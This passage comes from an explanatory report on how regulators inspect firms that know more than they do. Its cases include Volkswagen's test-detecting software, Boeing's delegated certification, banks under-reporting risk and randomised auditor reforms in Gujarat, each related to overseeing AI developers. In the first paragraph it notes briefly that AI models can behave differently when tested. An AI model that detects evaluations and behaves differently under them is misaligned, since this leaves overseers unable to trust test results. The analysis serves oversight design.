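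The design is also poorly suited to finding lasting improvement. If a visit made a hospital safer for years, patients in the following weeks would benefit too, and the gap between visit weeks and other weeks would shrink. What the study does show is that inspectors see a hospital at its best, even when they arrive without warning. (AI models, too, can behave differently when somebody is testing them.)

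### Higher scores without better care

Few studies follow hospitals closely enough to show whether better scores mean better care. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, found two rigorous studies of external inspection, according to *A systematic review of hospital accreditation*. One was a randomised trial in 20 South African public hospitals. The other tracked MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, in English hospitals during a programme of infection inspections. Cochrane's reviewers could not draw firm conclusions from them. Castro-Avila and colleagues cite the 2016 edition of Cochrane's review when they describe the evidence as inconsistent and low-quality.

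The South African trial shows why compliance scores alone can mislead. Hospitals in an accreditation programme doubled their compliance with its standards in about two years, from 38% to 76%, while hospitals outside the programme stayed below 40%. But only one of the trial's eight separate indicators of quality, nurses' opinions of care, clearly improved. The trial included so few hospitals that it could have missed a modest benefit to patients.

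Reviews with looser criteria report more benefits. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* covers 24 studies of patients' health, of which 15 reported a benefit and five found none. Many of these studies compared high-scoring hospitals with low-scoring ones, but a well-run hospital is likely to have both good scores and fewer deaths whether or not inspections improve it. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* reports that accreditation brought no significant overall improvement in hospitals followed over time. Deaths in hospital rose. Accredited hospitals may have started to receive sicker patients, although deaths from heart attacks rose as well.

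### From a list of faults to an import ban

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects the factories that make medicines for Americans, including many in India and China. Its sanctions get more severe in steps, much like those of the enforcement pyramid.

1. At the end of a visit, inspectors give the managers a written list of the faults they have seen. The company normally has 15 working days to reply.
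2. If the faults are serious and the reply is inadequate, the FDA can send a warning letter, which it publishes. It may also refuse to approve new medicines from that factory.
3. The FDA can put a foreign factory on an import alert, which lets officials stop its products at the border without testing them.
4. The government can ask a court to seize products or order a company to stop selling them. Companies often accept a consent decree, an agreement that a judge enforces. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges.

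An import ban lets the FDA punish a factory it cannot close. But the agency has sometimes exempted medicines from a ban to avoid shortages, so a company that makes a scarce drug has less to fear.

American drug factories usually get no warning of a routine FDA inspection. Foreign ones have often had up to 12 weeks' notice, enough time to clean a laboratory or rewrite its records. The FDA tried short-notice and unannounced visits in India in 2014 and 2015, and the share of inspections with the most serious result rose by almost 60%, according to Katherine Eban's *Bottle of Lies* (2019). Inspectors may have chosen more suspicious factories for these visits, so surprise might not explain the whole increase. The FDA still ended the experiment, but in May 2025 it announced that it would make many more unannounced visits abroad.

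The FDA may struggle to find enough staff for inspections. GAO reported in 2024 that the agency had carried out 36% fewer drug inspections in the 2023 financial year than in 2019, and that about one in six of its inspector posts was vacant. Inspectors complained of heavy travel and lower pay than industry offered. In 2025 the government cut about 3,500 jobs at the agency. It said it had spared inspectors, but it dismissed some of the staff who arranged their travel.

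### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy sold cheap copies of well-known medicines around the world. To get them approved, it had to send regulators its own test results, much as an AI developer might have to show officials its own safety tests. In 2004 a manager asked Dinesh Thakur, who worked on the company's research data, to check whether those results were genuine. Thakur concluded that Ranbaxy had invented data for many of its products. He resigned in 2005 after the company's leaders failed to correct the problem, and he wrote to the FDA.

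Some of the false data concerned stability tests, which show whether a medicine still works after months on a shelf. A laboratory is supposed to test samples from one batch at intervals, for example after three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy ran some of these tests on the same day or within a few days of each other. An inspector who read the finished report would have seen plausible results. Thakur could tell the FDA which results to doubt and whom to ask about them.

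Even then, the sanctions came slowly. FDA inspectors visited one of the suspect factories in February 2006, and the agency sent a warning letter in June. It waited until September 2008 to block imports of about 30 medicines from two factories. Ranbaxy signed a consent decree in 2012. The next year its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven crimes, and the company paid $500 million in penalties and settlements, of which Thakur received about $48 million as a whistleblower. This was nearly eight years after he first wrote to the FDA, and for the first three of those years American patients could still buy medicines from the factories he had warned about.

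## What goes wrong when a firm knows its technology better than the inspector?

Ranbaxy had to invent data to deceive its inspectors, but a firm that understands its technology much better than its inspectors do may not need to forge anything. It can design a product that detects when it is being tested, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. It can also employ the people who do the inspecting, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, or supply the figure by which officials judge it, as large banks have done with their risk models.

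### A car that recognised the test

Before selling a new car in the United States, a manufacturer must show that the car's exhaust stays within a limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help to form smog. In the standard laboratory test, a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds while the car's wheels turn on rollers. The schedule is public and the same for everyone, which makes the results comparable but also lets engineers know exactly what the test will involve.

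Software can recognise a laboratory emissions test from simple clues, such as wheels that turn while the steering wheel stays still. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that, from the 2009 model year, Volkswagen put software in some of its diesel cars that turned on the full emission controls only when it detected a test. The cars passed in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. The laboratory test had almost no chance of detecting this breach, and running it on more cars would not have helped.

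The discovery began in November 2012, when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, asked for tests of diesel cars sold in the United States. It wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low emissions, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers who did the work at West Virginia University. Slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) show that his team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

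The engineers attached portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them around California. They also drove one of them nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways, between California and Washington State. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road and another five to 20 times. Both cars turned out to be Volkswagens, and both had passed in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator. The third car mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the standard was achievable.

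The road test showed that the cars behaved differently outside the laboratory, but it could not reveal the software. Regulators still had to find the cause, and there were possible innocent explanations, such as steep hills or a faulty part. High emissions on the road were also common. ICCT (2014) combined 97 trips by 15 diesel cars and found that they emitted, on average, about seven times the European limit.

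After the university's final report in May 2014, regulators questioned Volkswagen for months without getting an admission. The company announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but the repaired cars still emitted too much. Its engineers admitted to the software on 3 September 2015, nearly 16 months after the report, because the regulators had made clear that they would not approve the 2016 diesel models without a convincing explanation, and Volkswagen stood to lose a year's sales.

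EPA issued a notice of violation two weeks later. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties. It had already agreed to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion, largely to buy back or repair cars and compensate their owners. But a manager who put the chance of discovery at 1% would have calculated the expected cost of the $4.3 billion penalty as only $43 million.

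In the Volkswagen case, inspection failed first. The standard was a numerical limit, and the law explicitly banned the kind of software Volkswagen used. Driving a few cars on ordinary roads would have revealed the problem years earlier, at a small cost. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that after the scandal broke, EPA told manufacturers it would add tests designed to find such software. These tests work best if manufacturers can't predict them.

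### Inspectors on the company's payroll

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. The law lets the agency delegate much of this work to the manufacturer. At Boeing, selected employees test and approve parts of the design on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing pays them. The FAA is supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety for itself.

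In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. These figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made the plane harder to handle close to a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS repeatedly and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

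In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in an internal document that it updated six times between 2015 and 2018. It never told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

In 2013 Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an older system, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. One goal of the 737 MAX programme was to let pilots switch to the plane without simulator training, which would save airlines money.

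In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that made MCAS much more powerful. It could now work at lower speeds and move the stabiliser, the surface on the tail that tilts the aircraft up or down, by 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. About three hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee couldn't establish whether the technical pilot knew.

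Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about the wider range of MCAS many times, and that FAA staff had watched the new version in test flights. An international panel of aviation regulators partly agreed. It found that the FAA knew about MCAS, but that the information had reached separate groups in fragments and Boeing had not updated all the certification documents. The FAA had originally planned for its own staff to approve two safety assessments that covered MCAS, but it delegated approval of one in December 2016 and of the other in January 2017.

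Some of the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA noticed problems. In December 2015, one asked colleagues whether a single faulty sensor could make MCAS dangerous. Such questions stayed inside Boeing. In a company survey the next year, 39% of these employees said they had experienced "undue pressure".

The FAA was also poor at checking their work. In 2015, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's reviews often turned up paperwork errors instead of serious safety problems. Penalties were small. To settle earlier cases, Boeing agreed in 2015 to pay $12 million, with up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. The full $36 million would be less than 0.05% of the $80 billion in gross profit it made from 2010 to 2015.

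Even so, the first failure was in the standard. After the first crash, an FAA team drafted a review that identified gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no breaches of the rules, so even an inspector who caught every breach would have had nothing to cite. If Boeing had been required to report dangerous test results and to resubmit a system after a major change, the FAA would have had a chance to see the problem before approving the aircraft. The international panel believed that FAA engineers would probably have demanded a special technical paper on MCAS if they had known all the details. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 such papers for the 737 MAX, none specifically about MCAS.

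### What changed at Boeing

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command. The Act also gives the FAA a say over which of the manufacturers' employees may act on the FAA's behalf. Boeing also redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors.

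The FAA also took back from Boeing the final check of each newly built aircraft, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In 2023 it tried to return this power to Boeing. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing, reports that the inspector general found that officials had no objective criteria for returning it and had relied on only three inspections for the 787. The plan was delayed after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

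The next attempt was more careful. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the final certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported that its findings about production quality were comparable whether Boeing or the FAA had issued the certificates. On 20 July 2026, it returned the job entirely to Boeing. Alternating weeks let officials compare Boeing's work directly with their own, but the announcement includes no figures, and Boeing knew it was being compared.

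The experiment provides little evidence about the failure that caused the crashes. A final certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches its approved design, and the flaw in MCAS was part of that design. Boeing employees still do design work on the FAA's behalf under a broader authorisation, which the agency renewed for three years in May 2025.

### Banks that measure their own risk

A bank's capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators want banks to hold more of it against riskier assets, but many bankers regard it as expensive. The international Basel rules let large banks use their own supervisor-approved models to estimate many of these risks, and a bank that reports less risk needs less capital.

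Germany introduced this approach for loans in 2007. A bank that adopted it estimated how likely each borrower was to default, and a formula turned the estimate into a capital requirement. Other banks kept a simpler method that did not depend on their own estimates. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied the change using records of individual loans from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. Banks moved their loans to the new method in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under both methods at the same time.

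Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had estimated, according to an earlier version of the paper by Behn and colleagues. That is 50 to 100 unpredicted defaults per 10,000 loans. The financial crisis began soon after the reform, so honest forecasts might also have been too optimistic. But loans made under the new method defaulted more often than those under the old one, although the banks held less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. The published version adds that banks with more to gain under-reported risk more.

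The standard failed first, because it let a bank's own risk estimates decide how much capital the bank needed. Supervisors could have spotted the problem sooner by comparing those estimates with actual defaults and with the interest banks charged. Defaults take time to appear, but interest rates are available as soon as a bank makes the loan.

Regulators can check a bank's risk estimates faster when they cover its trading in shares, bonds and currencies. Each bank reports its "value at risk", a loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. If losses exceed the reported figure more often, the bank has probably understated its risk. The capital requirement is the reported figure times a multiplier. Under the 1996 Basel rules, the multiplier started at 3 and rose, to a maximum of 4, with the number of days in the past year on which losses exceeded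 the reported figure.

The table applies this rule to an invented bank whose true value at risk is $100 million. It assumes that daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, and it leaves out other parts of the capital formula.

| Reported value at risk | Days a year with a larger loss | Multiplier | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2 or 3 | 3 | $300 million |
| $80 million | About 8 | 3.75 | $300 million |
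| $60 million | About 20 | 4 | $240 million |

Understating the risk by a fifth gains the bank nothing once the multiplier has risen. Understating it by two-fifths saves $60 million, because the multiplier has reached its ceiling. The bank also saves money in the meantime, since the multiplier rises only after the losses have happened. (A supervisor can order a bank with so many bad days to improve its model, which makes the strategy riskier than the table suggests.)

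In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) tested whether real banks respond to this incentive. They compared each bank's capital in one quarter with the number of days in the next quarter on which its losses exceeded the reported figure. Banks short of capital, and so with the most to gain from reporting a low figure, had substantially more of these days. In their 2014 first draft, a typical fall in capital (one standard deviation) tripled the number of such days.

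Market turmoil could produce the same pattern without any dishonesty, because it can reduce banks' capital and make their models inaccurate at the same time. The researchers therefore also looked at how banks behaved around a point in the Basel rules where the benefit of under-reporting changes suddenly, and this behaviour supported their explanation. Sizova later found evidence of under-reporting in a larger dataset.

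In the regulation of banks' trading risk, the penalty failed first because it was limited and came late. Anyone who saw a bank's daily results could count the days on which it lost more than it had predicted. Checking the results each day would reveal a pattern sooner than a yearly count, but supervisors would still need a penalty large enough to remove the gain from understating risk.

### Can regulators do without delegation?

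Defenders of delegation argue that only the firm has enough expertise. View from the Wing counts about 400 certification engineers at the FAA and at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing, and concludes that the agency could never reproduce the company's technical organisation. Houben (2018), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk (Digest Summary)*, similarly explains that regulators use banks' own figures because banking is too complex for them to do the analysis themselves. Aviation authorities around the world delegate, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years.

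The American safety record seems to support them. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death in total. But many things besides certification keep passengers safe, and this record leaves out both 737 MAX crashes, because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian.

The firm's experts can also be wrong. In June 2016, a Boeing employee asked what MCAS would do if its sensor failed. A colleague answered that it would shut down immediately, but it did not do so in either crash. An outside engineer might have made the same mistake, but would have had less reason to accept a reassuring answer.

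Regulators will always need firms to do much of the testing, but they don't need equal expertise to check it. The West Virginia engineers exposed Volkswagen without reading its software, and checking the German banks' estimates required only those estimates and the results. At Boeing, the FAA needed to see the ten-second test, which is much easier than designing an aircraft.

This is partly hindsight. A new airliner produces so many test results that officials who received them all might still have overlooked the important one, as they overlooked the fragments they did receive about MCAS. A regulator therefore needs enough experts to recognise what matters, and managers who listen to them. The committee found that senior FAA managers overruled their own specialists on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

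Delegation is easiest to defend for routine work that officials can repeat on a sample, such as the final check of a finished aircraft, and much harder to defend for new systems, which have no track record to compare. The FAA's policy already made this distinction, but the agency relied heavily on Boeing's own account of what was new. AI developers have similar power when they write their own safety frameworks, because they choose which risks to test for.

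## What has helped inspectors who know less than the firm?

Regulators that know less than a firm have tried paying somebody else to examine it, targeting inspections better, rewarding people who report breaches, making the firm prove that it is safe, and stationing officials there long enough to understand it. The strongest evidence, from a randomised experiment in India, supports changing who chooses and pays the auditor.

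### Auditors whom the firm doesn't choose

Since 1996, factories likely to cause heavy pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of what they emit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

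Factories, auditors and officials all told researchers that the audit reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but factories paid 24,000 on average, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system on 473 factories. For two years, about half of them, chosen at random, followed new rules:

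- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee averaging 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

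Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. When the engineers repeated the measurements, they found that only 41% did. Auditors had placed most of their readings just under the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit, and the new system cut such false reports by about 80%. A difference in skill can't explain the result, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly on factories that had not hired them.

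The factories also polluted less. Average pollution fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because honest audits put only the worst polluters at serious risk of a severe penalty. The board threatened closure or cut off electricity over 70% of the time when a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when a factory exceeded it by less than 50%.

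The size of the fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. The researchers believed these high readings because the factories had long records of breaches. The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, although auditors reported higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the effect could fade if the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

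Proposals to audit AI developers should settle who picks the auditor. A draft bill released in Congress in June 2026 would require the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have "independent verification organizations" review developers (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If developers can choose a lenient auditor, twice-yearly audits may only produce more reports like the old ones in Gujarat.

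Re-checking would be harder for AI, though. Any competent engineer can measure smoke from a boiler by an agreed method. A second team could rerun a developer's safety test and expose an invented result, but if the test is too weak, both teams will get the same reassuring result. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year in such cases.

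### Twice as many inspections

During the same period, the board and the researchers tested whether more inspections would help. They randomly chose 481 of 960 heavily polluting factories for extra inspections, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary of the design by J-PAL, a network that runs field experiments. Each chosen factory was to get at least one extra inspection early in the year and had a two-thirds chance of another in each later quarter. That makes about three extra visits a year, and it more than doubled the number of inspections. The board could not choose where the extra visits went.

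Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that extra inspections only slightly improved the factories' compliance. The extra inspections also found fewer extreme polluters than the board's usual inspections, because its staff already had a fair idea of where to look. When staff chose which factories to visit, they inspected half of them less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. In the researchers' simulations, inspections targeted by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

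This is a good argument for letting inspectors use their judgement, but it doesn't show that they knew enough. The threefold figure comes from a model of how factories respond, not from a direct comparison. The same study concluded that the board's information about pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An inspector may know which factories are generally dirty without knowing what they emit when she isn't there.

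The two experiments overlapped, so the researchers measured the effect of honest audits on pollution only at factories without the extra inspections. Together, the experiments suggest that this regulator needed accurate information more than extra inspections. Doubling the number of inspections did little to raise the expected penalty because most of the new ones went to factories with little to find.

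There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a regulator mainly needs help deciding which model to examine, which test to repeat and when, rather than which companies to visit. Inspectors could start with results that look surprisingly good, or with a model that the company's own staff began using earlier than planned. Random checks are still useful because they show whether such clues are reliable, and they stop a developer from learning exactly what attracts attention.

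### A smaller fine for owning up

Inspectors wouldn't need to find breaches at all if firms reported them. Many regulators offer a lighter penalty to firms that do. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when a firm would accept the offer. If it reports a breach, it pays a reduced fine *r* for certain. If it stays silent, it risks the full fine. A firm that cares only about average costs will report only if

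*r* ≤ expected penalty for silence

The developer that weakened its safety test saved $20 million a year and faced an expected penalty of $5 million. It would therefore report the breach only if the reduced fine was $5 million or less. A cautious company might pay slightly more to avoid the uncertainty. The table shows what happens at other detection rates, assuming one inspection a year, a full fine of $100 million and a 50% chance that the regulator punishes a breach it finds.

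| Detection rate | Largest reduced fine the developer would accept | What it still gains from the breach after reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 million | $19.5 million |
| 10% | $5 million | $15 million |
| 40% | $20 million | Nothing |

If the regulator detects only 1% of breaches, it must waive almost all of the fine to get a developer to report one. It then learns that the test was weak, which is useful if it can order a better one, but the developer has little reason to run a proper test next year. Lowering the fine further would make this worse, because a firm that can confess without penalty has no fine to fear when it breaks the rule.

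Self-reporting saves inspectors' time. Suppose a regulator gives each of 100 firms a 10% chance of inspection, which takes about ten visits. If 30 firms break the rule and all report it, the regulator needs to inspect only the other 70 at the same rate, which takes about seven visits. If the reduced fine for reporting equals the expected penalty for not reporting, the same firms break the rule as before. Kaplow and Shavell proved that for any inspection system without self-reporting, a system with it can produce the same behaviour at lower cost. Their model assumes that an inspection always reveals the truth, which is optimistic for AI.

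American environmental data fit the theory. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, studied an EPA programme that reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the authorities had recently taken enforcement action against them. Some of those facilities may have had more violations to disclose, but the result does not support replacing inspectors with self-reporting.

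A regulator can also punish a company separately for failing to report a breach. Under American law, a company that fails to report a release of hazardous substances can be fined, or its managers imprisoned, on top of any penalty for the release itself. The added penalty gives companies more reason to report, but, like bad publicity, it has little effect when inspectors rarely find the breach.

### Paying insiders to talk

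Employees often know what their company is hiding, as Dinesh Thakur did at Ranbaxy. But they risk their careers by reporting it, so some laws protect them from retaliation and others pay them.

The largest American reward scheme is the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government. A nurse who knows that her hospital bills Medicare for treatment it never gave can sue the hospital on the government's behalf. The Department of Justice may join, and if the case succeeds she normally receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. NBER's *Assessing the Impact of The False Claims Act on Healthcare Delivery* counts more than 7,000 health care lawsuits by whistleblowers since Congress strengthened the law in 1986. The government recovered over $32 billion from these lawsuits.

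The effect on other firms may be worth more than the recoveries. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) examined several successful Medicare cases with settlements totalling $1.9 billion. He compared spending after the lawsuits with what it would probably have been without them, and estimated that the lawsuits had saved nearly $19 billion by deterring similar fraud. The scheme is cheap by comparison. *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes his figures of less than $108.5 million in public costs for all the lawsuits filed in 2018 and $4.29 billion in payments to whistleblowers since 1986.

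The exact ratio of ten to one deserves some doubt. Leder-Luis chose large cases that succeeded, and a typical lawsuit presumably achieves much less. The blog post accepts his conclusion but criticises his method of constructing the comparison, which lets him draw on data from different periods and so gives him an extra choice to make. Some of the spending that was cut may also have paid for treatment that patients needed. But even if the true saving were a tenth of the estimate, it would be far larger than the public cost of a year's lawsuits.

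These rewards wouldn't normally cover an engineer who knows that an AI safety test was weak, because a weak test doesn't by itself defraud the government. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending in early November, after its sponsor tried in September to pass it without a full debate. The bill would protect people's jobs, but an AI engineer who gives up valuable shares to speak out may also need a reward.

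Whistleblowers are especially useful to an inspector with little expertise, because they can explain what to look for as well as where to look. But the few employees who know about a weak test can keep a secret more easily than a hospital's whole billing department can.

### Making the firm prove that it is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a firm's plant or product is safe enough. The firm has to make this argument, whereas normally an inspector has to show that the firm has broken a rule. The firm may not operate until the regulator accepts the safety case, so if it withholds something the regulator needs to know, it risks delaying its own project.

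After the Piper Alpha disaster, Britain required each offshore oil and gas operator to identify its major hazards and show that it controlled them. On 6 July 1988, workers on the platform started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 men died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry (1990) found that government inspections had been too superficial to test how the platform managed safety. Cullen recommended the new requirement, and regulations made it law in 1992.

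British waters have not had a disaster on that scale since, but this is limited evidence of improvement because such disasters were already rare. There had been one in about 21 years of production, which began in 1967. At that rate, the chance of having none in the 34 years from 1992 to 2026 would be about one in five. Other things changed too. For example, the government moved offshore safety to a different regulator, and operators fitted better shut-off valves.

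British nuclear plants also need safety cases, from design to dismantling, but accident records give little reason to prefer this system to the American one, which relies more on detailed rules. Britain has had no reactor accident as serious as the Windscale fire of 1957 since it began licensing nuclear plants, and the United States has had none as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They left more than 40% of the hazards unresolved, and careful work would have identified the fire risk that destroyed the aircraft. The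 independent adviser and the military officials who were supposed to check the document missed these faults.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to prove a system safe will look for evidence that it is. She would have them look for ways it could fail. Her objection is serious when the firm writes the safety argument and only the firm fully understands it.

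A safety case would help a regulator get information that an AI developer has but would rather not share. The regulator could refuse to accept the argument until it saw the test records, without having to prove a breach first. A safety case would help much less if the developer was honestly wrong. Officials would still need enough expertise to notice a weak test or a missing hazard, and to decide how much evidence is enough.

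### Inspectors who stay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. They have offices on the site, walk through the plant, watch maintenance and read the operators' logs. Over several years, they learn what is normal there, which an inspector visiting for a week can't do.

It is hard to measure how much resident inspectors help, because every plant has them and serious accidents are rare. One near miss shows that having them on site isn't enough. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The leak had gone on for years while resident inspectors were at the plant. GAO concluded in 2004 that the commission's inspections had produced inaccurate and incomplete information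 about the plant's condition. The commission had also let the owner delay a shutdown that was meant to check for such damage. The owner later agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements its employees had made to the commission.

Bank supervisors also concentrate on individual firms. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest banking groups. Large banks send supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the teams spend most of their time reading them. They also meet managers regularly and ask open questions, such as how the managers became comfortable with a particular decision. If an answer worries them, they can examine the underlying data. Most of this work can be done away from the bank, and British supervisors generally work from their own offices.

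Comparing closely supervised banks with others is difficult because supervisors spend more time on banks that are large or in trouble. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and its supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) therefore compares pairs of banks of the same size in different districts, where only one of the two is among the largest in its district.

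The banks that got more attention held less risky loans, had steadier earnings and suffered less in downturns, without growing more slowly or making less profit. This is the best evidence that supervision reduces risk, and it suggests that the reduction doesn't have to cost the bank much. But the comparison wasn't randomised, and the most prominent bank in a district may be more cautious for other reasons. It also provides little evidence about the very largest banks, which most resemble frontier AI developers in wealth and political influence, because they are near the top of any district and have few matches.

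### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors can see a problem and still fail to act in time. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Most of its deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

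In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The table gives the main steps the review describes.

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Found serious weaknesses in the bank's plans for a sudden loss of deposits, but still rated this area satisfactory |
| May 2022 | Criticised the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit |
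| August 2022 | Lowered the bank's rating for management and began preparing an agreement that would require repairs |
| November 2022 | Issued a formal finding about how the bank modelled interest-rate risk |
| March 2023 | Were still working on the agreement when the bank collapsed |

By then the bank had 31 open warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. The review blamed supervisors both for underestimating the danger and for acting slowly. They kept collecting evidence and seeking agreement among themselves, and staff felt pressure to burden banks less because of a recent policy change. The bank had also moved to a new supervisory team because it had grown so fast, and the team needed time to get to know it.

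When the bank's own model showed that rising interest rates would hurt it more than its limits allowed, managers made the risk look smaller by changing the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their money in the bank. Other banks have understated their risks to regulators through the same weakness, which is that a bank can change the assumptions in its own model.

The Federal Reserve was judging its own supervision, and one of its governors, Michelle Bowman, called for an independent investigation. But the dates are hard to explain away. More inspectors would probably just have issued more warnings. The bank needed a supervisor who would limit its growth or force it to reduce its risk in 2021 or early 2022, when there was still time.

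### When supervisors side with the firm

Reluctance to act can be a sign of regulatory capture. A supervisor who hopes for a well-paid job at the bank has a material reason not to annoy it. Capture can also be cultural. Supervisors who spend every day with clever, confident managers may begin to see the world as those managers do, even if they expect no reward.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, what had gone wrong with its supervision. He reported in 2009 that staff deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to disagree with their superiors. One staff member told him he had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

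Secrecy makes capture harder to notice. Supervisors promise confidentiality so that banks will talk openly, but this also prevents outsiders from seeing when supervisors have been too lenient.

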